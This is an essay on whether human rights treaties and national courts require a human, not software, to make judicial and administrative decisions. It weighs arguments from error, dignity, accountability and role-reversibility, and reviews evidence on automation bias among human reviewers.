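Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights has read it so broadly that it is a tempting source for new rights. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024), the Court held that Article 8 requires states to protect people from serious effects of climate change. Vos cites this case as an example of imaginative interpretation but is still not sure that Article 8 covers human decision-making.

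Article 8 imposes duties about procedure. According to the Council of Europe handbook, when a government interferes with someone's private life, the European Court looks at how far the decision-makers took people's views into account and what safeguards were available. An automated system could fail this test. In 2020 a Dutch court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court relied on Article 8, but its main objection was that neither the people affected nor the judges could check how the system worked. The government could have met that objection by publishing more about the system, without adding caseworkers.

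### The right to life

The strongest rulings against mechanical decisions concern the death penalty. Article 6 of the Covenant forbids arbitrary deprivation of life. The law of St Vincent and the Grenadines required judges to sentence every convicted murderer to death. In *Thompson v St Vincent and the Grenadines* (2000), the Human Rights Committee found that executing Eversley Thompson under this law would be arbitrary, because the sentence depended only on the category of the crime. Nobody had considered whether death was appropriate given his circumstances and those of the offence.

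The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *Boyce v Barbados* (2007), which concerned four men sentenced to death for murder. Barbados allowed defendants to raise defences such as provocation, but the court reasoned, in effect, that a defence helps a jury decide whether someone is guilty of murder and does not let a judge distinguish more culpable murderers from less culpable ones.

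A ban on mechanical sentencing does not imply a ban on sentencing by machine. In both countries, human beings took every step: jurors weighed the evidence and a judge pronounced the sentence. The law was arbitrary because it forbade the judge to weigh anything. Thompson could also ask for a pardon from officials who had complete discretion, but the Committee held that this was inadequate because officials may decide on pardons for many reasons unrelated to the case.

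These rulings require a court to consider each case individually. They would prohibit a program that imposed death for every murder, just as they prohibited statutes that did so. They do not settle whether a state could use a program that weighed the offender's history, motive and remorse, which depends on whether a court must be human.

The Human Rights Committee came closest to treating the absence of a human as a wrong in itself when discussing autonomous weapons. In General Comment 36, its 2018 guide to the right to life, it wrote that autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It concluded that states should not develop or deploy such weapons unless their use has been established to conform with the right to life and other international law.

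The word "unless" makes this much weaker than a ban. The Committee left open the possibility that a weapon without compassion could comply, for instance if it distinguished soldiers from civilians more reliably than people do. General comments are also influential but not binding, and a rule about killing is hard to extend to the allocation of school places. The passage is still useful to reformers because the Committee treated a lack of human compassion and judgement as relevant to a treaty right. In the mandatory death penalty cases, by contrast, the Committee and the Inter-American Court objected to the lack of discretion.

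### Collective expulsion

Article 4 of Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention prohibits the collective expulsion of foreigners. The European Court has interpreted it to mean that a state may not make a group of foreigners leave without a reasonable and objective examination of each person's case. A border agency that issued removal orders from a spreadsheet would clearly be open to challenge under this rule.

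The leading cases again concern human officials. In *Čonka v Belgium* (2002), police in Ghent summoned Slovak Roma families on the pretext of completing their asylum files, then detained and deported them. Each person received an individual order, but the wording was identical, and the European Court was not convinced that the authorities had genuinely considered each family's situation.

The Court later held that the examination does not always have to include an individual interview. In *Khlaifia v Italy* (2016), three Tunisians who had reached Lampedusa by boat received almost identical orders sending them home. The Court found no collective expulsion, because the men had been able to raise any objections they had. The Protocol requires that people have a genuine chance to argue against their removal and that the authorities examine their arguments appropriately.

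That ruling badly weakens the case for deriving a right to a human decision from the Protocol. If a person need not always meet an official, an online form might provide the chance to object, and it is unclear whether software can examine an objection "appropriately". There is some evidence that the Court assumes a person will do the examining. In *Hirsi Jamaa v Italy* (2012), the Italian authorities had intercepted migrants at sea and taken them to Libya. The Court noted that the crews had no training in interviewing and no interpreters or legal advisers. But it mentioned this as proof that nobody had examined the migrants' cases at all.

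Article 13 of the Covenant is more explicit about who reviews an expulsion. A foreigner who is lawfully in a country may have the case reviewed by "the competent authority or a person or persons especially designated by the competent authority". A designated reviewer must therefore be a person, but a government could say that its immigration agency is the competent authority and uses software to review cases. The article also lets a state withhold the review for compelling reasons of national security, and it does not protect people who entered unlawfully.

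### Inhuman or degrading treatment

The prohibition of torture and of inhuman or degrading treatment would be the most useful treaty provision for reformers who want a right to human judgment, because it is absolute and non-derogable. If a solely automated decision were degrading in itself, neither cost nor emergency could justify it.

*Jabari v Turkey* (2000) comes close to addressing this question. An Iranian woman who feared execution by stoning for adultery asked for asylum in Turkey. The authorities refused to consider her claim because she had not applied within five days of arriving, so nobody meaningfully assessed what would happen to her in Iran. The European Court held that the "automatic and mechanical application" of such a short time limit was incompatible with Article 3 of the Convention, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment.

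Under this ruling, a government would clearly lose if it rejected late asylum claims without reading them, whether it used software or, like Turkey, had officials do it by hand. The Court called for rigorous scrutiny of the danger to the applicant, but the case did not raise the question of whether a sufficiently careful program could provide it.

The argument that automation itself degrades people must rest on dignity. In *Bouyid v Belgium* (2015), the European Court held that a police officer degrades a person in custody by slapping him, even if the slap causes no serious injury, because it shows a lack of respect for his dignity. Someone could argue that a state shows a similar lack of respect when it takes away a person's income or liberty without any human considering the case.

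Treatment must reach a minimum level of severity to violate Article 3, and few people would think an automated parking fine or a correct automated pension calculation comes close. Some automated decisions do have terrible consequences, such as leaving a family destitute, but the complaint would then rest on the destitution, and it would be just as strong if a human official had caused it. To establish a right to a human decision under Article 3, a court would have to find that the manner of deciding was degrading even when the result was correct, and no ruling discussed here supports that.

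### National courts and legislatures that go further

Italian administrative judges have developed an express requirement of human involvement. The education ministry had used software to assign thousands of teachers to schools, and the software sent some of them far from home with no apparent regard for their preferences. The teachers sued. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held in judgment 2270 that agencies may use algorithms but that an algorithm counts as an administrative rule. People must be able to find out what the rule is, and judges must be able to review it fully.

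In December 2019 the Council of State went further, holding in judgment 8472 and two companion rulings that the decision process must always include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or refuting the automated result. The judges called this principle non-exclusivity and drew it largely from Article 22 of the GDPR. They stated it without any exceptions, although Article 22 has some.

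Non-exclusivity requires only a human contribution somewhere in the process, so an official who had the power to correct the software's assignments might satisfy it without looking at most of them. Italy's parliament has since adopted the principle by statute, first for public procurement in 2023 and then more broadly in Law 132 of 2025. The 2025 law reserves for judges every decision on interpreting the law and assessing evidence. In public administration, it limits AI to supporting a person who remains solely responsible for the decision. As written, the 2025 law is close to what Redemocratize proposes, but a later parliament could repeal it.

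In decision 2018-765 DC, the French Constitutional Council reviewed the law that let agencies automate decisions about individuals. Senators had objected that an agency that follows a self-revising algorithm gives up a power the constitution entrusts to the government. The Council rejected most of the challenge. In its view, the law merely let an agency use an algorithm alone to assess each person's situation, applying rules and criteria the agency had set in advance.

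The French Constitutional Council accepted that software can provide individual assessment. Its limit on self-revising algorithms ensures only that people control the rules. The Council also counted several safeguards in the law's favour, including judicial review, in which the judge could demand information about the algorithm, and a ban on fully automated appeals. But the constitution, as the Council interpreted it, does not require a human to make the first decision.

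Courts have been stricter about their own work. In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Colombian Constitutional Court reviewed a case in which a judge consulted ChatGPT while deciding whether an autistic child should have to pay for treatment. It did not overturn his ruling, but it held that AI may not replace a human judge. The Supreme Court of Pakistan wrote in 2025, in a passage Satterthwaite quotes, that the legitimacy of justice depends on the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened". Each judgment binds only its own country, but if enough national courts agreed, the European Court or the Human Rights Committee could cite them as evidence of what people now understand a tribunal to be.

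### Whether interpretation can fill the gap

The case for relying on interpretation starts with the European Court's practice of treating the Convention as a "living instrument" and reading it in the light of present-day conditions. In *Tyrer v United Kingdom* (1978), for example, it held that birching a 15-year-old boy on the Isle of Man was degrading, though British courts had imposed the same punishment until 1948. The Council of Europe handbook lists the living-instrument doctrine among the general principles that bear on AI, along with the rule that rights must be practical and effective rather than theoretical or illusory. A judge could reason from these principles that a hearing before software is not a real hearing.

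Interpreting existing treaties to require a human decision-maker avoids the delay of adopting a new treaty text. Protocol No. 15, which made modest procedural changes to the European Convention on Human Rights, opened for signature in 2013 but took effect only in 2021 because every member state had to ratify it.

The handbook describes the European Court's existing guidance on AI as limited and does not try to predict future rulings. It adds that national authorities may have a margin of appreciation, meaning some latitude in how they apply the Convention. But a state that claims a pioneering role in a new technology bears special responsibility for striking the right balance between the technology's benefits and people's rights.

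Shany thinks the existing treaties leave a gap, and that current law cannot fully capture certain features of AI systems, including their "lack of humanity". He warns against relying too much on judges and expert bodies to update the treaties, and against overloading rights drafted for other purposes. He sat on the Human Rights Committee when it adopted General Comment 36 and was its rapporteur for that text, so his view of what interpretation can achieve carries some weight.

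Shany also reports why many human rights lawyers disagree. Some fear that a long list of new rights will devalue the old ones. Others think it is risky to admit that a gap exists, because a government that wants to automate its courts could quote reformers who say that Article 6 doesn't guarantee a human judge.

Whether existing treaties already require a human decision-maker depends on the decision. For trials and the first hearing after arrest, a court should be able to find the requirement through interpretation, because it would only have to hold that words such as "tribunal", "judge" and "officer" mean what everyone took them to mean when the treaties were written. The treaties have no such words for decisions by welfare offices, employers and schools, so a court would have to turn a right to raise objections, or to appeal, into a duty to have a person make every initial decision. Judges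 may hesitate to impose such a large expense on governments without clearer authority in the text.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group from both houses of the British parliament, reached a similar conclusion about domestic law in its report of 14 September 2026. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, describes existing law as fragmented and ill-equipped to prevent harm. People may not know that AI played a part in a decision, which threatens their right to an effective remedy. The UK's data protection regulator was less worried, according to the legal analysis site Mondaq. It told the committee that the challenges AI poses to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

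The committee recommended a new AI Bill and an independent oversight body. It also wants the government to use its existing powers under data protection law to make clear that simply having a "human in the loop" does not count as meaningful involvement in an automated decision. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) explains that the committee meant people who lack the information or independence to scrutinise the system's output.

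This only partly supports Shany. The committee examined whether British law protects rights well enough, and a country's statutes can be inadequate even if the treaty behind them is sound. Its findings suggest that people cannot count on judges to develop the necessary safeguards case by case, since someone who doesn't know a decision was automated will never challenge it in court on that ground. The committee also urged the government to set a timetable for ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention, but ratification would not create the missing right, because the convention leaves the content of its safeguards to other law.

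The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, according to Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the deadline passed with no commitments.

In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) recalled that he had suggested considering "whether and how" to amend the European Convention for the machine age. In his 2024 lecture, he dismissed a right to refuse consent as useless, since organisations would collect consent as routinely as websites do for cookies. But in a 2026 speech reported in New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026), he asked when a person or business should be able to agree to a judicial decision by machine.

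In 2024, Vos tentatively proposed a new right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence. He admitted that it is hard to say which decisions those are. He put removing a child from its parents and switching off life support at one end of a spectrum, and calculating pensions and benefits at the other. A fraud case against a claimant falls somewhere in between, because it may begin with arithmetic, but deciding whether she lied or made an honest mistake requires understanding people.

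## Reasons for a right to human judgment and the objections to them

Existing treaties probably require human judges in court but leave most other decisions open, so reformers have to argue for the wider right on its merits. A non-derogable right needs an unusually strong argument. The flaws of today's software could justify a right for now, but hardly one that holds whatever the cost.

### Mistakes a person would notice

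The most familiar argument concerns errors:

1. Software makes some serious mistakes that a competent person looking at the case would notice.
2. A state must take reasonable steps to avoid serious mistakes about people's rights.
3. So a competent person must look at each case before the state takes a right away.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), by the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, argues at length against the right, but its introduction includes a story that supports this argument. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. The software had made a mistake, which no one noticed until one conscientious person checked the result.

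Huq objects that people who check a program's work introduce mistakes of their own. Suppose a program decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong. Officials then review every file. They correct 150 of the 200 mistakes but wrongly reverse 3 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 294 mistakes. The agency ends up with 344 wrong decisions instead of 200.

Something like this may have happened in American courts. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple formula for calculating prison terms, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. That doesn't prove that the new sentences were worse, because judges might have been fitting them more closely to each offender, but Huq doubts that explanation. He also cites two studies in which probation officers made a risk assessment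 tool's predictions less accurate by overriding them.

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad, but some are worse than others. If officials review only refusals of benefits, the only mistakes they can add are payments to people who should not receive them, while correcting a wrongful refusal may save a family from eviction. Criminal courts accept more wrongful acquittals to have fewer wrongful convictions. A state could reasonably make the same choice about benefits, so the argument from errors can hold even if human review increases the total number of mistakes.

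The argument that human judgment is needed to avoid serious mistakes depends on whether people make fewer of them than programs do. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that letting a program decide whom to release could cut repeat offending from 20 percent to 10, though other researchers dispute that anyone can predict violence by a particular person. If such results are correct, the duty to avoid serious mistakes becomes a reason to use the program. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes because residents wanted people to choose where to dig, and the people found far fewer defective pipes.

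### A person or a member of a class

Another argument would apply even if the program made few mistakes:

1. A state should judge people by their own conduct and circumstances.
2. A program judges them by how other people with similar records behaved.
3. So a program should not judge people.

A program that advises on bail might give a young man a high risk score because others of his age with similar arrest records often missed their court dates, even though he may be unlike them. The legal philosopher Alon Harel raised this worry at a meeting in London, recorded in Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Expert Workshop on Human Rights and Algorithms in Decision-Making* (2019). He suggested that society should treat people as able to change, and that a person may have a right to "unbelong" to the class a machine has put him in.

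The second premise is false as a general claim. A judge who refuses bail because, in her experience, men like this one run away is also judging him by his class. A program can take account of anything in the file that is recorded in a form it can use. Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, a form may have no box for a claimant to explain that her payslips are missing because her employer went bankrupt. Language models weaken this reply because they can read a letter in which she explains the gap, though they may not give it the right weight.

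Huq thinks a narrower version of the argument has some force, and explains it with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, so its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past sees that it is blue. Both are probably right, but only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour. If it had been red, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue.

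Suppose an agency finds a claimant guilty of fraud only because nine in ten people with her pattern of earnings lied. The agency's belief is like the laptop owner's, since the agency would have found her guilty even if she had been honest. Huq accepts that such evidence is a poor basis for punishment, because people have less reason to obey the law if obeying it won't protect them. But he regards deterrence as the state's interest, not the claimant's. This seems to overlook an honest claimant's own interest in being able to avoid punishment by telling the truth.

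Even this narrower argument only limits the evidence that may be used against someone. It applies equally to an official who relied on the same statistic, and to the human judges who imposed mandatory death sentences. It does not rule out a program that examined what the claimant herself had written and done. Predictions are different because they concern what someone has not yet done, so every forecast, human or automated, has to draw on how people have behaved before.

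### Someone who answers for the decision

A claimant who loses her income may want someone to blame as well as a correct result:

1. When a state takes a right away, someone must be able to justify the decision and bear responsibility for it.
2. A program cannot bear responsibility.
3. So a person must make the decision.

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes one reason it might matter who explains a decision. Officials who have to write down their reasons worry about their reputation, their colleagues' opinion and being overturned on review, and these worries push them to decide carefully. A program has no reputation to lose, so having to explain its decision would not make it more careful, even if the explanation were excellent.

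Redemocratize adds that organisations could use software to escape blame by claiming that "the AI decided". SCHUFA similarly tried to pass responsibility to its customers.

The problem with this argument is that someone can be responsible for a decision without having made it. When Uber's systems deactivated drivers, the Dutch authority could readily identify a party to fine. A minister can answer for a benefits program in the same way. Huq points out that people choose a program's goals and training data, so its decisions are based on human reasons, although people supplied those reasons long before the claimant applied. Once in the code, they may be harder to change after a decision than the reasons a court writes down. He adds that states often give no reasons at all. The US Supreme Court, for instance, does not have to explain why it refuses to hear an appeal.

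The minister's answer would still be incomplete, because she could explain why the program gives so much weight to missing payslips but not why the state believes that this claimant lied. Someone has to look at the claimant's case to explain that. They could do so after the claimant complains, so a right of review would often be enough, as long as people learn of the decision in time to ask for a review.

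### A judge who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment without assuming that humans judge better. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect the argument from errors to "wear thin as technology evolves". They rely instead on what they call role-reversibility:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
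2. A program can never be a defendant.
3. So a program should not judge people.

Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict could one day be tried by other citizens, and she judges with that in mind. The defendant might also have served on a jury. Citizens who judge one another on these terms are ruling themselves, and they would not be if they handed the task to something that can never be tried. The two scholars half-jokingly allow that robots could serve as judges once they can also be defendants.

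In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) describe this as a deontic reason, meaning one about what people owe each other. It is meant to hold even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense". They also connect it with mercy, because judges who can imagine themselves in the defendant's place are more disposed to be merciful. They think mercy is impossible to automate, even in principle.

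Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility matters because of the substantive ends it serves, and that a state with AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. One such end could be to stop a ruling group from imposing penalties it will never face. A program does not belong to such a group, as human judges might. If the same program judged everyone, the ministers who ordered it and the engineers who built it would have a reason to make it fair.

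Role-reversibility also fits some human decisions badly. An official who decides asylum claims in her own country is a citizen and cannot need asylum there, so she and the applicant could never change places. She might imagine fleeing to another country, but that connection is looser than the one between juror and defendant. Redemocratize's list includes asylum, so a reformer would need another argument to cover it.

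Huq rejects mercy as a basis for the right because nobody is entitled to mercy. But a person can have a right to ask for something without having a right to receive it. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles anyone sentenced to death to seek a pardon, though no state has to grant one. Similarly, a defendant could have a right to a judge who is capable of mercy.

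One experiment tested whether a language model responds to sympathy as judges do. In an earlier study, Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The study varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically or less favourably, and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The defendant's character had a large effect on the judges' decisions, though their written reasons didn't mention it, and precedent had no detectable effect. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not.

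Someone who values mercy could take this as evidence that human judges have a quality GPT-4o lacked. But the defendant's character was legally irrelevant to the appeal, so this could equally be evidence of bias. A judge who is lenient to a likeable defendant is harsher to an unlikeable one who did the same thing. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a developer could probably train a newer one to respond to sympathetic facts. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably say that such a model was only imitating mercy, because it could never need mercy itself.

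### Placing a person beneath a machine

The argument from dignity concerns the relationship between the person and the decision-maker:

1. The power to decide someone's fate places the decision-maker above that person.
2. Placing a human being beneath a machine is an affront to human dignity.
3. So no machine should have that power.

In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, Shany argues that automated decisions might suggest, "at least in the eyes of some", that machines rank above people. He also worries that algorithms treat people as "data shadows" instead of whole persons. In his view, a right to opt out, or to challenge the decision before a human, could reaffirm people's standing.

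Redemocratize is less cautious and argues that even a system that never made an error would be unable to understand what it means to be the person affected. It says the decision-maker should be mortal, embodied and conscious, with "genuine stakes in the outcome". The last requirement probably means that a judge should know what it is like for a life to go well or badly, since a literal stake in the outcome would disqualify every impartial judge. But an official who never opens the files also knows what that is like, and makes no use of it. A claimant needs an official who exercises understanding, and a rule can't guarantee that by requiring someone with the capacity for it.

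The first premise is also questionable. A driver who stops at a red light is under the power of the public authority that installed it, not of the light itself. Likewise, a claimant whose benefit is cut by a program is under the power of a ministry. A defender of the right could answer that a traffic light doesn't assess the driver, whereas the program decides whether the claimant is honest. That answer is plausible for decisions that condemn someone, but it doesn't apply to calculating a pension.

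Huq thinks dignity may favour automated decisions. A welfare applicant has to expose her failings to an official, a powerful stranger who may dislike her or be prejudiced against her. Applying through a program could be less humiliating. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users said they found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He also complains that "dignity" means too many things to settle much by itself. One survey found five meanings in US Supreme Court opinions alone.

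Shany concedes that some people would rather have a machine decide. If automated decisions harm dignity because people experience them as degrading, then people who don't experience them that way should be free to accept them, and a right to opt out is enough. To justify a ban that applies to everyone, a reformer would have to argue that automated decisions degrade even the people who ask for them.

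### What experiments show about perceived fairness

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments in the United States on how many people experience automated judgment as unfair. In September 2020 they gave each of 1,710 people a short story about John Smith, aged 25. Depending on the version, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, wanted bail on a drugs charge, or was awaiting sentence for manslaughter, and the decision always went against him.

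The researchers randomly varied who decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision-maker reached the result. The bail story described both the judges and the algorithm as able to predict risk "to a very high degree of accuracy". Readers rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average they rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the rating by 0.297 points and an understandable decision by 0.305. The researchers expected the algorithm to do worse in the sentencing story, where the decision called for moral judgment, but the gap there was not significantly larger.

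A second experiment, in March 2021, tested only the bail story, with 5,086 participants. They rated the human judge 0.578 points fairer than the algorithm. Holding a hearing raised the rating by 0.287 points and giving an understandable decision raised it by 0.295, whether the judge was a human or an algorithm. Together these add 0.582 points, so participants considered an algorithm that did both about as fair as a human judge who did neither. When the human and the algorithm followed the same procedure, participants still rated the human fairer.

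The researchers also estimated what explained the gap. Readers' doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29 percent of it and doubts about its thoroughness for 27 percent. Whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for only 12 percent, and whether he had a chance to make his case for 2 percent. These estimates depend on a statistical assumption that nobody can test, but if they are roughly right, most of the explained gap comes from concern about errors and might shrink as people see better software. The readers were also judging a stranger's case, before most people had used a chatbot, and someone waiting for her own bail decision might feel differently.

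In a later pair of experiments with 7,651 participants, a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found that this removed the gap in perceived fairness even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among some others.

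That result is a problem for reformers because, if people are satisfied by a judge who hardly looks at the case, a government can make its procedure seem fair without giving anyone meaningful human involvement. Public opinion is therefore weak evidence of what the right should require, and it may change. Huq suspects that treatment people find dehumanising today will seem ordinary to their children, and Shany himself ties part of his case to "the present transitional phase", in which dealing with other humans is still the norm.

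### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the state's software should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's usual standards. Courts could enforce these requirements, along with others on due process, privacy and equality that he leaves for later work. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he explains that this is a claim to treatment by a well-calibrated instrument more than a claim to a correct decision.

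Huq's main reason is that software fails systematically. MiDAS made the same kinds of mistake tens of thousands of times, and correcting one person's case would not have fixed the cause. A court enforcing the right Huq proposes could have ordered Michigan to repair or withdraw the program, which would have protected people who never complained. Individual appeals can also make a system less fair. Huq imagines a grading program whose critics are mostly wealthy parents of students who deserved their low marks. If human reviewers give in to them, the number of wrong grades rises, and the benefit goes mostly to wealthy families, who needed it least.

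Huq also leaves more to human judgment than the title of his proposal suggests. He considers machines suitable for frequent decisions that depend on prediction and have plenty of past data, such as bail and many welfare decisions. He excludes decisions with an ethical element, including much of what courts do in trials, but he treats this as a technical limit, not a moral one. He wrote in 2020 that machines could not make ethical decisions for the foreseeable future. Language models now produce moral arguments on request, so his limit could shift with the technology in a way that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's could not.

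Huq's proposal does little for a person whom a good program gets wrong. If a tool is right 98 times out of 100, the other two people have no complaint under the right he proposes, however plain the mistake in their files. Someone also has to decide what counts as good calibration. Huq acknowledges that the common measures of false accusations can't all be equal across racial groups at once, so reducing unfairness on one measure increases it on another. Choosing between these measures is a political decision and seems a poor one to leave to industry standards.

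A state could owe people both sound software and a person who considers their case. Huq would reply that human review costs money and may add errors. This objection is strong where officials override good predictions on a hunch, but much weaker where they correct factual errors, such as a background check that confuses two people, because the claimant has information that the program lacks.

It can also be hard to tell whether a human made a decision. *The right to human decision*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear, and predicts that hybrids of the two will blur it further. Suppose an official asks a language model to summarise a claim and draft a refusal, then changes two sentences and signs it. She and the model both contributed, and she may not know whether she would have reached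 the same result alone. Huq points out that because people design every program, a right to some human contribution would be satisfied automatically. He concludes that the right must mean human judgment at a particular moment, after the software has classified the person.

Unclear boundaries do not by themselves rule out a strict right. The ban on degrading treatment has no exceptions, even though courts still argue over what counts as degrading. Some cases are also clear, such as the claims that MiDAS rejected without anyone considering them. But a government under pressure will look for the least human involvement that satisfies the rule, and a rule without exceptions gives it more reason to do so, because it has no lawful way to ask for an exemption.

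### A machine that is more accurate and gives true reasons

Better software would undermine some of these arguments but not others. Suppose a benefits agency tests a program for several years, and independent auditors confirm that the program wrongly decides 2 claims in 100 while the agency's officials wrongly decide 10. The program reads everything claimants send. It also gives true reasons, meaning that a different answer on the point it cites would have changed the result. It refuses one woman's claim because the wages she reported don't match her employer's records.

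No such program is known to exist, and better models alone may not produce one. Hu (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, audited how fairly language models judge cases and found that neither a model's size nor its release date made a significant difference. But officials don't always meet the standard either. The federal judges, for example, left the defendant's character out of their reasons.

The argument from errors supports using this program, because the agency would wrongly decide 800 more claims in every 10,000 if it kept its officials. It can still justify a demand to check how the errors are distributed. A program that is wrong in 2 of every 100 cases on average could be nearly always right about employees and usually wrong about people with several casual jobs. But regular audits could detect that, and so could officials who review a sample of cases.

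The argument from individual treatment holds only if the program's true reasons are the wrong sort of reasons. "People in your district often lie" might be the program's true reason for refusing a claim, and it would still be objectionable. The woman with the mismatched wages can't make this objection, because the reason in her case concerns her own conduct.

Giving the claimant the true reasons for the decision meets half of the demand for accountability, because she then knows why she lost and can contest the employer's records. She still needs someone with the power to correct the decision, but the agency can appoint that person without having a human decide every claim. Reputational pressure on officials also matters less here, since it exists mainly to restrain human discretion, and the auditors have already established that the program is reliable.

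The program's accuracy and honesty don't affect the argument from role-reversibility, because the program will still never claim a benefit or lose one. The argument from dignity also still holds for anyone who finds it degrading to be judged by a machine. Redemocratize openly prefers a flawed decision by an accountable human being to a flawless decision by a system. In this example, though, 800 people in every 10,000 would get a wrong decision because of that preference, and many of them would surely rather have had the right one.

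If the program sentenced people to prison with the same advantage in accuracy, many people who would accept it in the benefits office would hesitate. A better explanation than the higher stakes is that a sentence expresses the community's blame for what the offender did, and a program isn't a member of the community. Checking wages against records expresses no blame, at least until the agency accuses the woman of fraud. The higher stakes can't be the whole explanation, because they also make accuracy more valuable.

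### Which arguments could justify a rule without exceptions

A rule without exceptions needs a reason that still holds as software improves or human judgment becomes more expensive. The argument from errors doesn't justify such a rule, because it supports only a right that a state may limit when it can show that its software is more accurate than its officials, and perhaps a duty to show this before it automates anything.

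The arguments from individual treatment and accountability could each support a strict rule, but not a rule that a human must decide. One rule could forbid a state from ever punishing people on group statistics alone, and the other could require it always to name an official with the power to correct a decision. Neither would be very expensive, and an agency could obey both while a program made most of its initial decisions.

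Of the five reasons, only role-reversibility and dignity could justify excluding machines altogether, because only they are objections to the machine itself. They are also the most disputed. A reformer has to show that they outweigh hundreds of avoidable mistakes, and neither seems strong enough for routine benefit decisions. The case for excluding machines is much stronger for criminal verdicts and sentences, because these decisions express blame, the roles of judge and defendant are reversible, and the treaties' references to tribunals and judges already support it. The case may also be stronger for decisions to remove a child from its parents.

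The comparison with torture supports a strict rule in only some cases. A state can always obey the ban on torture by doing nothing. It can also always wait to imprison someone, or to stop a benefit it already pays, until a person has considered the case. But a new applicant gets nothing while she waits for an official, so a strict rule can prolong the harm it is supposed to prevent.

A good moral argument is not enough to turn a claim into a human right. Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, found that states and reformers have justified new human rights with three elements: moral claims, an analysis of the problem the right would solve, and broad political support. He offers these mainly as a description of how new rights have won recognition, not as a test of which ones deserve it.

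A right to a human decision does fairly well on this test. Michigan and California provide examples of the problem, and *The right to human decision* lists endorsements from the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. But much of this support is for non-binding guidelines and for letting people appeal important automated decisions to a human reviewer. Governments have shown far less interest in giving up automation altogether, so the right with the broadest political support is one that other interests can outweigh.

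## How much protection human review gives in practice

Governments are more willing to offer people a human reviewer than to give up automation, so the value of the right depends heavily on whether reviewers correct wrong decisions. Experiments suggest that reviewers correct some wrong decisions, miss others, and change some right decisions to wrong ones. How often they do each depends on who they are and what information they have.

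### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI.

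Experts also defer to AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. The important question was whether the percentage was above or below 25. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate to the other side of that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

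The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7 percent (38 of 560 assessments). Because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, the experts must have given in more than 7 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make them give in more often, but it did make their mistakes larger.

People may also give a machine's advice too little weight. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a 2019 laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In many of the other cases, though, they may already have agreed with the algorithm.

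Officials may be better at checking automated advice than the people in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and often no knowledge of it. The four that found no bias all tested experts on their normal work. The survey suggests that the online workers had no incentive to check the AI's advice. But an official whose manager counts closed files has a similar incentive to hurry.

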